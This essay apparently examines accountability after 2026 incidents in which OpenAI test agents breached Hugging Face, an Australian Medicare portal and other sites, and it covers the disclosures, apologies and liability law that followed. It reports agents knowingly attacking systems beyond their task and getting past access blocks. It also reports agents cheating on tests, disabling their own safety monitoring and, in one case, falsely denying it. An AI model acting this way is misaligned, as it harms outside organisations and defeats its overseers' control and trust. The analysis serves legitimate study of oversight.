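None of the questions covered what staff knew or why they let the test continue. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents got into other systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first sighting in May and the week after the attack, when OpenAI failed to notice it.

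METR's review had other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work, although METR said that it had marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

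METR was open about these problems. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editing decisions. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and provided more data when they found gaps. This was a serious effort, but in Bovens's terms METR was at most a partial forum. It could question OpenAI about the agents but not about its managers, and it had no power to impose consequences.

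### What Hugging Face asked for

Delangue didn't sue OpenAI. He met its executives and then, on 25 July, publicly asked the company to release the agents' traces (complete records of what they did) so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help people build cyber defences. "The first autonomous agent cyber attack is an unprecedented event," he wrote, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. "It deserves an unprecedented response." OpenAI had used the same word to describe what its models could do.

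Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, joked that he had "issued an invoice", but the request wasn't really for compensation. Hugging Face wanted the computing power so that developers in its community could build defences, which would have helped many people the attack hadn't affected. It wouldn't have directly repaid Hugging Face for the time its staff spent cleaning up.

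Hugging Face asked OpenAI for its agents' traces and $100M. OpenAI replied by promising a technical report, but it hadn't publicly agreed to either request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared.

Delangue got part of what he wanted on the traces. OpenAI let METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, and both August reports quote from them. But it didn't release the full set with those reports, and it limited METR's report to 30 word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. Other researchers therefore can't check METR's conclusions against the original material. The transcripts contain passwords and methods of attack, which is a reason to withhold some of the material, but eWeek pointed out that OpenAI could remove those details and still let researchers study how the agents behaved.

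There appears to be no public record of OpenAI providing the $100 million of computing power. OpenAI helped with Hugging Face's forensic investigation and added the company to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. This help has some value, but it is much less than Delangue requested.

OpenAI also spent heavily on its own investigation. Its staff said at Black Hat that they had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, although the computing may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. The investigation benefited Hugging Face by helping to explain the breach, but it wasn't a remedy.

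Hugging Face's decision not to sue is weak evidence of whether it had a good case. Companies often prefer to keep a useful relationship, and OpenAI was a customer. In September, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a deal to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia may not want to fight OpenAI in court either, since Fortune lists OpenAI among its major customers. Government investigations don't depend on what Hugging Face wants, and several had begun by November.

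### The dispute over "rogue" and "misaligned"

NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, reflected a common reading of OpenAI's first statement, which didn't use the word "rogue". OpenAI's August post used "misaligned" instead and described agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate about the attack itself, since nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. But people at OpenAI decided to let the test continue in June and to resume testing in July.

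Nguyen and colleagues object to "rogue" and "misaligned" because the words hide these decisions, which is much the same objection Medsker and Virmani make to "autonomous behavior." They published their article alongside a Princeton University report that uses the term "AI model hazards" for what it describes as conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. They worry that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved strangely will end up with a scientific puzzle that the company understands better than anyone else, whereas regulators are used to asking questions like who let the tests resume on 7 July and what that person knew.

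Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, similarly holds that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when their agents cause trouble, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as a refusal to treat agents as independent actors. In effect, Ferguson treats an agent like any other tool that a business uses.

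Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The two positions are compatible because he was worried about punishing Rytr for what its customers might do, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents. His view may not apply in every area of law, though. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Hutchins similarly said that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

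The best reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that the models' behaviour was one of the causes. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Others found the same message board and refused to join, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." A weak sandbox can't explain that difference, because both groups could get out of it. If investigators looked only at network settings, they would miss whatever made some agents go along with the attack, and a later model might behave the same way somewhere else. METR therefore wants such investigations to cover the training data, The Decoder reported, including experiments that remove parts of it to see how behaviour changes.

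However, the models' behaviour also depended heavily on OpenAI's choices. After the incident, its researchers measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI also designed the training that had rewarded cheating. So "misaligned" can fairly describe what the models did without excusing the company. "Rogue" is a worse description because it suggests an employee who ignored a well-run company's rules.

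Nobody could reasonably have expected agents to turn a software store into a message board, so it would be harsh to blame OpenAI for being surprised in May. By 5 July, however, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system. It didn't need to predict which flaw they would use next to see that they might get out again and restrain them.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". The agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed, despite the new restrictions. Security experts told Forlini that such incidents will probably continue because advanced AI is so hard to control. If they are right, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents on 8 July is more excusable, but its decision to resume the tests on 7 July is harder to defend.

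## OpenAI's apology to Australia and the disclosure of other incidents

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching the records of its earlier training and testing for other organisations that its agents had affected. By 12 August 2026, its security team had noted that an agent had got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service almost two months earlier. Australians learned of it from their prime minister on 24 September.

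Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in parliament on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on these documents, which reflects badly on OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, on the government.

### From the breach to the announcement

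OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of working out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such questions train models to find and interpret published statistics. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency, and then tried the Medicare portal. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

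OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, counting in Australian time. The usual figure of 84 days, given in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those 83 days and knew about it for at least 29.

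OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. It was five paragraphs long and ended with "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, much as an independent researcher would after finding a flaw in a government website. But OpenAI's own model had used the flaw to get in, so Services Australia needed to be told about the intrusion as well as the vulnerability.

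OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach, though Altman may not have known about it yet.

The government was also slow. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff found the email after almost 36 hours, on a Friday afternoon. On Monday they started testing whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday 15 September the agency confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI offered a briefing. OpenAI's choice of words probably caused some of this delay, because a report of a vulnerability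 looks less urgent than a report of a break-in.

Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported Albanese's complaint that OpenAI was slow. The complaint is justified, but his own government had the email for the last 14 of the 97 days between the breach and his announcement. Officials needed some of that time to confirm the flaw and secure the portal. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. So the government also cared about when the breach became public, and its staff apparently didn't expect OpenAI to keep it secret.

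### What the agent did on the portal

Albanese said the agent had got around repeated blocks on its requests, reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI's first public statement mentioned only "aggregate health statistics and internal file names".

Some security researchers doubted that there had been a hack. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the portal's code sent visitors to an entry point that needed no password. The files the agent wrote might have been just chart images, which the portal created whenever a visitor asked for a chart. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that he couldn't understand the fuss over "an AI agent reading a website".

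In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had made the server "carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface", read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The researchers were therefore right that the agent needed no password, but it did more than read a website, and Albanese was right about the written files. OpenAI's public statement two weeks later did not mention the test file.

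OpenAI also changed its account of whether the agent obtained login credentials. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but in the apology 18 days later it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Its investigators probably kept looking and found more. But OpenAI said it had delayed notice to give agencies a detailed account, and after at least 29 days that account was still wrong on an important point. It could have sent a rough warning in August and corrected it later.

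Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders had to rely on descriptions from a company and a government that were both under criticism.

### What OpenAI apologised for

OpenAI published its apology on 28 September, four days after Albanese's announcement. It was clearest about the delay, writing that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner". On the breach, it wrote that the access "should not have happened" and that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". But OpenAI didn't say it was a mistake to let a model without full safeguards operate on live government websites, and the published extracts of the apology give no reason for this decision.

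In his opening statement to the parliamentary committee on 6 October, Kwon said that the models accessed websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The written apology used "not authorised to". The spoken wording is a weaker admission, because employees often do acceptable things without being directed to, but doing something unauthorised breaks a rule. Authorisation also matters in computer crime law, so a lawyer may have preferred "directed", though it could just be loose drafting.

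Kwon was more direct about the aftermath. He said the company's response "was not good enough" and explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He now thought it better to warn people early, even with partial information. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. Although this advice is awkward coming from the company whose agent had just got into one such website, it is sensible because criminals can use agents too.

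According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (Tilo, 2026), OpenAI accompanied its apology with promises to help the affected agencies understand the incident, notify any further agencies promptly and directly, provide credits for cyber defence, and set up a taskforce drawing on independent Australian experts. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the taskforce is due to propose, before the end of 2026, better rules for reporting such incidents.

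OpenAI had said it would "take accountability" partly through this kind of work with Australia. But a taskforce that advises on future policy isn't judging what OpenAI did in June, even if its members are independent, so "make amends" would have been a better description.

### How the Medicare case does on the five tests

OpenAI was too slow to notify some agencies, as it has more or less conceded. It told the Victorian Department of Health on the same day as Services Australia, but did not tell the New South Wales crime statistics bureau until 18 September or AIHW until 24 September.

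OpenAI had decided that the AIHW incident fell below its threshold for disclosure, because the material its agents downloaded seemed to be public and their attempts to get past access controls had failed. But most people would want to know about such attempts, even failed ones. OpenAI told AIHW within about a day of Albanese's announcement and of a report by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that had found signs in public records of agents probing AIHW's website. OpenAI may have been planning to tell the institute anyway, but the timing looks bad.

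The case does better on outside questioning. Unlike METR, Australian politicians were free to ask about managers' decisions, and they questioned Kwon in public. He gave at least one useful answer, agreeing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, still found it "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions". *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't supplied harder questions. Duniam's irritation is understandable, but asking hard questions is the committee's job. One member used some of the time with Kwon to ask for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI, according to *OpenAI contrite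 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). A harder question would have been why OpenAI's email and its apology differed on credentials.

Altman also declined to appear and sent Kwon, a senior executive, to Australia in his place. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that a separate Senate inquiry had called the chief executives of both companies, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that neither company would attend its hearing. An Australian committee probably can't compel an American executive who stays in America, so its power to demand an explanation depends partly on how much the company wants Australia's goodwill, and OpenAI wanted it enough to send Kwon.

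OpenAI has offered help but no compensation. The breach left Australia with costs, since the Medicare portal was offline in late September and the government set up its own taskforce and a rapid review. None of the promises Tilo lists would reimburse those costs. The cyber defence credits are Australia's share of a $1 billion worldwide fund.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have faced a penalty either. In October, the government was still considering whether the breach violated Australian law. Information Age's 1 December account mentions the taskforce, the review and planned AI safety legislation, but no fine or charge. It's too early to conclude that Australia won't penalise the company.

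Smalley and Greig reported that OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff, but no outsider appears to have tested this claim. Kwon's promise to notify people immediately is easier to check, because anyone who receives a notice can make its date public.

The criticism that companies accept blame without being held accountable applies better to OpenAI here than to the makers of the coding agents, who mostly accepted very little blame. OpenAI accepted a good deal of blame, at least for its slow response, and so far the consequences have been embarrassment and some help that it chose to give. But a parliament did make it answer questions, which didn't happen in Crane's or Lemkin's case.

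### Who made the other incidents public

Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a base for cheating on tests. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it.

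OpenAI then wrote that "our misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". By that date it had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, and it did not email Services Australia for another five days. Perhaps the wiki story prompted the email. Even so, OpenAI was publicly promising more openness while withholding a more serious incident.

OpenAI has published much more since then. By 16 October, it had released accounts of 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, Forlini reported in Fortune. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these two cases, because outsiders were unlikely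 to discover a problem with its internal monitoring.

| Incident | Who knew beforehand | Who made it public first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI confirmed its role 5 days later |
| German wiki, earlier in 2026 | OpenAI, for some weeks | Reuters, in early September | OpenAI acknowledged it after the report |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by 12 August; Services Australia, from 11 September | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September | 97 days from the breach, and 43 from OpenAI's record of it |
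| Four June cases published in October | OpenAI, which learned of three in August or September | OpenAI, in October | About four months from the events |

A victim, a news agency and a prime minister each disclosed one of the three best-known incidents before OpenAI did. OpenAI began publishing more of its own cases only after these embarrassing disclosures. This may be a real change of policy, or OpenAI may have concluded that the incidents would become public anyway.

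The public list is also incomplete. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, which suggests that some organisations know about incidents that the public doesn't. One case can affect several organisations, so the number of unpublished cases may be 80 or fewer. OpenAI is still conducting its review, which covers testing back to November 2025 and about 50 petabytes of data. In September, the company expected it to take months.

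### Anthropic's claim to be faster

Anthropic appeared before the same committee as Kwon on 6 October. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised access by its models to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had found any. Pearlman took this as an apparent dig at OpenAI.

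*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke out of their test environments and breached other organisations. To its credit, Anthropic itself announced in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations. But it hadn't named them by late September, which makes it difficult for anyone else to ask them when they heard. They may have wanted to stay anonymous, which would be a good reason not to name them. Even so, the July disclosure is weak evidence for or against Orr's claim.

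Orr was also describing a hypothetical case to a committee that had just heard a rival apologise, which made it easy to promise speed. His promise would presumably apply from when Anthropic discovered a breach. OpenAI would have missed that standard by about three weeks, but even a company that met the standard would have told Services Australia almost two months after the breach if it had noticed as late as OpenAI did.

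Other developers publish less about such incidents. Meta has disclosed some cases of its own. Google and xAI publish model cards, which cover a model's testing and limitations, but neither appears to keep a public list of agent incidents like OpenAI's. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because their agents behave better, because the companies haven't searched as hard, or because they have found incidents and not disclosed them.

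### Volunteering more than the law requires

OpenAI can fairly argue that it has published more than it had to, since no law seems to have required it to disclose most of these cases. It complained in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It says it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for incidents, many of which the victims might never have noticed. If it had kept quiet about Medicare, it might have avoided the prime minister's anger, the hearing and the bad headlines. If critics treat a long list of incidents as proof that a company is uniquely dangerous, its competitors will learn not to look for incidents of their own.

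This is a good argument against punishing OpenAI for disclosing, but a much weaker one for leaving disclosure to OpenAI, because the company that owns the records also decides what counts as an incident, when to publish it and how to describe it. All three decisions affected what Australians learned, without OpenAI having to lie. OpenAI's threshold would have left out the attempts on AIHW. The company delayed warning Services Australia because it wanted a complete account, and its first public statement left out the test file that it had already described in a private email.

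Outsiders found some incidents that OpenAI had missed or hadn't yet published. Transluce used public records to find agents probing two American data websites as well as AIHW. OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating. But this kind of checking works only when agents leave traces the public can see. The traces of the Medicare breach were on a government server, and the government hadn't noticed them.

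OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents. They have a reason to support such a rule, because it would also require competitors that disclose less to publish their incidents.

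## Whether an admission of fault creates legal liability

In August, OpenAI wrote that early warnings about its agents "should have" triggered a faster response. This was an admission of fault in the ordinary sense, but it didn't mean OpenAI owed Hugging Face money. In American and Australian courts, a public admission is only evidence, which the company can try to explain away at trial. The claimant still has to show that the facts support a recognised legal claim.

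Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, named negligence, product liability, and laws against unfair or deceptive business practices as possible grounds for liability (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He expected "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clearer statute.

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

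A judge decides whether a company owed a duty, largely regardless of what the company has said. In California, everyone has to avoid injuring other people or their property, even without a contract, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This gives parties that have no contract with the company, such as Hugging Face, a reasonable starting point for arguing that it owed them a duty.

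An admission helps most in proving breach, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Dovuro v Wilkins* (2003), an Australian company had sold canola seed contaminated with weeds. It apologised to growers, told them that this should not have happened, and wrote that it had failed in its duty of care. The High Court of Australia still found that the company hadn't been negligent. A business may say such things to keep its customers' goodwill, and a court must decide whether the conduct fell below the legal standard.

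OpenAI similarly wrote that the Medicare access "should not have happened", which a court could read as regret about the result. A sentence like "we should have stopped the test on 27 June" would be much more useful to a claimant, because it identifies a particular decision as wrong.

A plain statement of cause can do more than an apology to help a claimant prove causation. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI worked it out, and proving it without OpenAI's disclosure would have been difficult. But Hugging Face would also have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the damage. OpenAI's own estimate that improved monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach supports that argument. OpenAI could reply that the improved version didn't exist in July or, more awkwardly given what happened in June, that staff might not have acted on the alert.

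An admission usually does not help prove the size of the loss. The claimant needs invoices, staff records and evidence of lost sales to do that.

### Which statements a court will hear

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. A party's own statements are exempt when the other side uses them. Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* extends this exemption to statements by people the party authorised to speak and by employees about their work. A claimant could therefore use OpenAI's blog posts against OpenAI, and Masad's post calling the deletion "Unacceptable" against Replit. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment to Rule 801, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but it concerns witnesses' earlier statements and does not change the exemption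 for a party's own.

The rule also covers statements by a party's "agent", which here means a person who acts for someone else. Crane's coding agent is software, so the "confession" he got from it is not an admission by Cursor, although he might be able to use it as a record of what the software produced.

Kwon's answers to the Australian committee would be difficult to use in an Australian court because parliamentary privilege, which protects what people say in parliamentary proceedings, stops litigants from relying on such testimony to prove fault. OpenAI therefore faced its toughest public questions in a setting where its answers carried little legal risk.

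A separate rule covers repairs. Rule 407, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, bars a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. The committee's note on *Rule 407* says this rejects "the suggested inference that fault is admitted". The rule is good because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions.

Some limits on this protection would help Hugging Face. Courts generally don't treat reviews of an accident as repairs, according to the legal reference work *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. A court might therefore exclude evidence of OpenAI's new restrictions but admit the technical report that explained why it needed them. The rule also covers only measures taken after the harm. OpenAI patched its package store between 5 and 7 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face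 could cite those repairs as evidence that OpenAI already knew about the danger.

A company can also lose the protection by denying that a precaution was possible. If Railway claimed that it couldn't have delayed deletions, PocketOS could show that Railway started delaying them soon afterwards.

Judges apply the rule unevenly. In *Limiting Limited Liability*, McQuillan (2023) blames this on the rule's failure to define which measures count. States also have their own versions. The Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* lets a claimant use a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect as proof of that defect. California courts don't apply the state's version to strict product liability claims, which require proof of a defect but not of carelessness.

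Rule 408 bars parties from using settlement offers, or statements made during negotiations, to prove that a disputed claim is valid. Without this rule, few companies would risk making an offer. Replit's promise of a refund might fall outside it, because Lemkin doesn't seem to have been pursuing a disputed claim. California's *Evidence Code section 1152* is broader and also covers money offered for humanitarian reasons.

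### How apology laws treat different sentences

Some places also protect apologies. California's *Evidence Code section 1160* excludes from evidence expressions of sympathy for someone's pain, suffering or death in an accident, if made to that person or their family. It doesn't protect a statement of fault, even one in the same sentence as the sympathy. It also applies only when the accident injured or killed someone, so it doesn't cover a company's apology for a deleted database.

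Australian law varies by state. In New South Wales, the Civil Liability Act 2002 protects an apology even if it admits fault, but Victoria and Western Australia don't protect an acknowledgment of fault. The law in Canberra, where Services Australia has its head office, is close to that of New South Wales, so OpenAI's written apology would probably be inadmissible there as proof of fault. Facts such as the date on which OpenAI found the breach would still be available as evidence.

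The table shows whether a claimant could generally use some invented sentences as evidence of fault.

| Sentence | US federal court | California court | New South Wales court |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are so sorry about your injury." | Yes | No, if said to the injured person or family | No |
| "We are sorry that you lost your data." | Yes | Yes, because nobody was hurt | No |
| "We are sorry. We should have stopped the test." | Yes | Yes | No |
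| "Our agent deleted your database." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We now delay deletions for 48 hours." | No | No, in a negligence claim | Yes, but it isn't an admission by itself |
| "We will pay $50,000 if you drop your claim." | No | No | No |

An apology doesn't necessarily prove that a company was at fault. A company that took every reasonable precaution could still say, "We are sorry that you lost your data."

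California's approach encourages companies to express regret without mentioning their own role. According to Advocate Magazine's *Defense apologies at trial*, most commentators consider such an apology incomplete or "botched". The New South Wales approach seems better for honesty, since a company can admit a mistake without the admission being used against it in court. However, a claimant who has heard a full admission may still have to prove the fault from documents.

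### How much a contract lets a customer recover

A paying customer may find it easier to prove fault than to recover the full loss, because software contracts usually cap what the seller owes, and an admission of ordinary carelessness doesn't lift the cap.

OpenAI's 2025 business terms limited its liability to the amount the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Its 2025 terms for individuals used the same period, with a minimum of $100, while Anthropic's equivalent terms used six months. Companies often revise these terms, so a customer with a claim would need the version that applied when the loss happened.

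In a hypothetical case, a small business pays $200 a month for a coding agent. After more than a year, the agent deletes data worth $150,000, and the seller admits that its product was at fault. The contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, or $2,400.

- Maximum recovery: 12 × $200 = $2,400
- Share of the loss recovered: $2,400 ÷ $150,000 = 1.6%
- Loss left with the customer: $147,600

A customer who had subscribed for only three months would get at most $600. It might get nothing, because many contracts also exclude claims for lost data or lost profits. Suing would cost far more than $2,400, so even a full admission of fault would expose the seller to little risk from this customer.

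There is a reasonable case for caps. The seller of a $200 subscription doesn't know whether the customer's folder holds a hobby project or a large business's only records, but the customer does and can make backups or buy insurance. Without any cap, the seller would have to charge everyone more to cover a few enormous losses. But a 1.6% limit leaves the seller little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to prevent the loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit, but a small business like PocketOS probably can't.

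Courts don't enforce every cap on liability. In California, a company can't use one to escape liability for deliberately injuring someone, and courts may also refuse to enforce a cap if the company was grossly negligent, meaning it fell extremely far short of reasonable care. Evidence that the company ignored an internal warning would therefore help a customer challenge a cap more than a public apology would.

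### When the only loss is money

Hugging Face and Services Australia never agreed to a liability cap for these incidents. But when a claimant has no contract with the company, courts readily compensate injuries, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them, and are much more reluctant when the claimant has lost only money.

For example, a huge gas leak began near Los Angeles in 2015, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. Judges worry that a single accident can cost an almost endless number of people money, with no obvious way to decide which of them should be compensated.

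The car rental businesses that used PocketOS could run into this rule if they sued Cursor or Railway. They lost a day's trade, but the deleted database belonged to another company. They might argue that the bookings were their property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Hugging Face is in a better position because the agents ran code on its own servers. Services Australia is in between because the agent got into its server and wrote a small file, but most of the cost probably came from investigating the breach and taking the portal offline.

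The rule can also affect customers. When a product doesn't meet a business customer's expectations, courts often limit the customer to claims under its contract, where the cap applies.

### The intent problem in American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law in the United States. It sets out criminal offences and also lets victims sue for some losses, so it could help those who would struggle to prove negligence. But it usually applies only when someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

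Ohm testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 and suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

The substitution shows why a prosecution would be difficult. An employee can intend to break into a computer, and a court can often attribute that intention to the employer. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would normally need to find a human at OpenAI who had the required intention. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agrees that agents don't act independently of their creators, but he doesn't think hacking laws are well suited to holding the creators liable.

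Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. OpenAI's admissions don't make a charge much more likely, because they concern carelessness rather than knowledge. Its description of "dangerous actions that no human directed" would help its defence.

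Some lawyers are more optimistic about such a case. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a part of the CFAA that covers someone who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off safeguards while a capable hacking model has a route to the internet could be reckless. They may be right about the damage, but the same provision also requires intentional access without authorisation, so recklessness alone isn't enough.

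Their two precedents are imperfect comparisons because both defendants deliberately sent software to other people's machines, while OpenAI deliberately ran a hacking test but meant the agents to stay in a sandbox. In one case, a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. In the other, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

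Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued to Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident can claim it didn't know agents could do this. He thinks that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing". This argument is more persuasive for negligence than for hacking, because a known danger calls for more care, but a company can know that a breach is possible and sincerely try to prevent it. Still, a company that kept running the same test after repeated escapes would find it increasingly hard to claim that the next one was an accident.

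President Trump ordered prosecutors in June to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order can't remove the need to prove intent. Cohen and colleagues noted in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

In the closest ruling, a federal court in March 2026 barred the AI company Perplexity from using its agent to help people shop on Amazon, according to Zefang Wu (2026). An appeal followed. The dispute is about access Perplexity wanted its agent to have, so it may be a poor guide to cases where an agent escapes from a test.

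Congress could change the law. Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA if their agents carry out cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He also recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when an agent causes serious physical injury or death. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for agents' hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A House bill from Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Nicholas Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). None of these proposals is law, and Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue'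 AI agents*, 2026).

Strict liability would make admissions of fault much less important, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But Ohm's version wouldn't cover a deleted business database and probably wouldn't cover the Medicare breach.

### The chatbot that did not answer for itself

Existing law already rejects the simplest excuse, that the machine was responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, applied for the lower fare and didn't get it.

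An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that its chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the customer's refund. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

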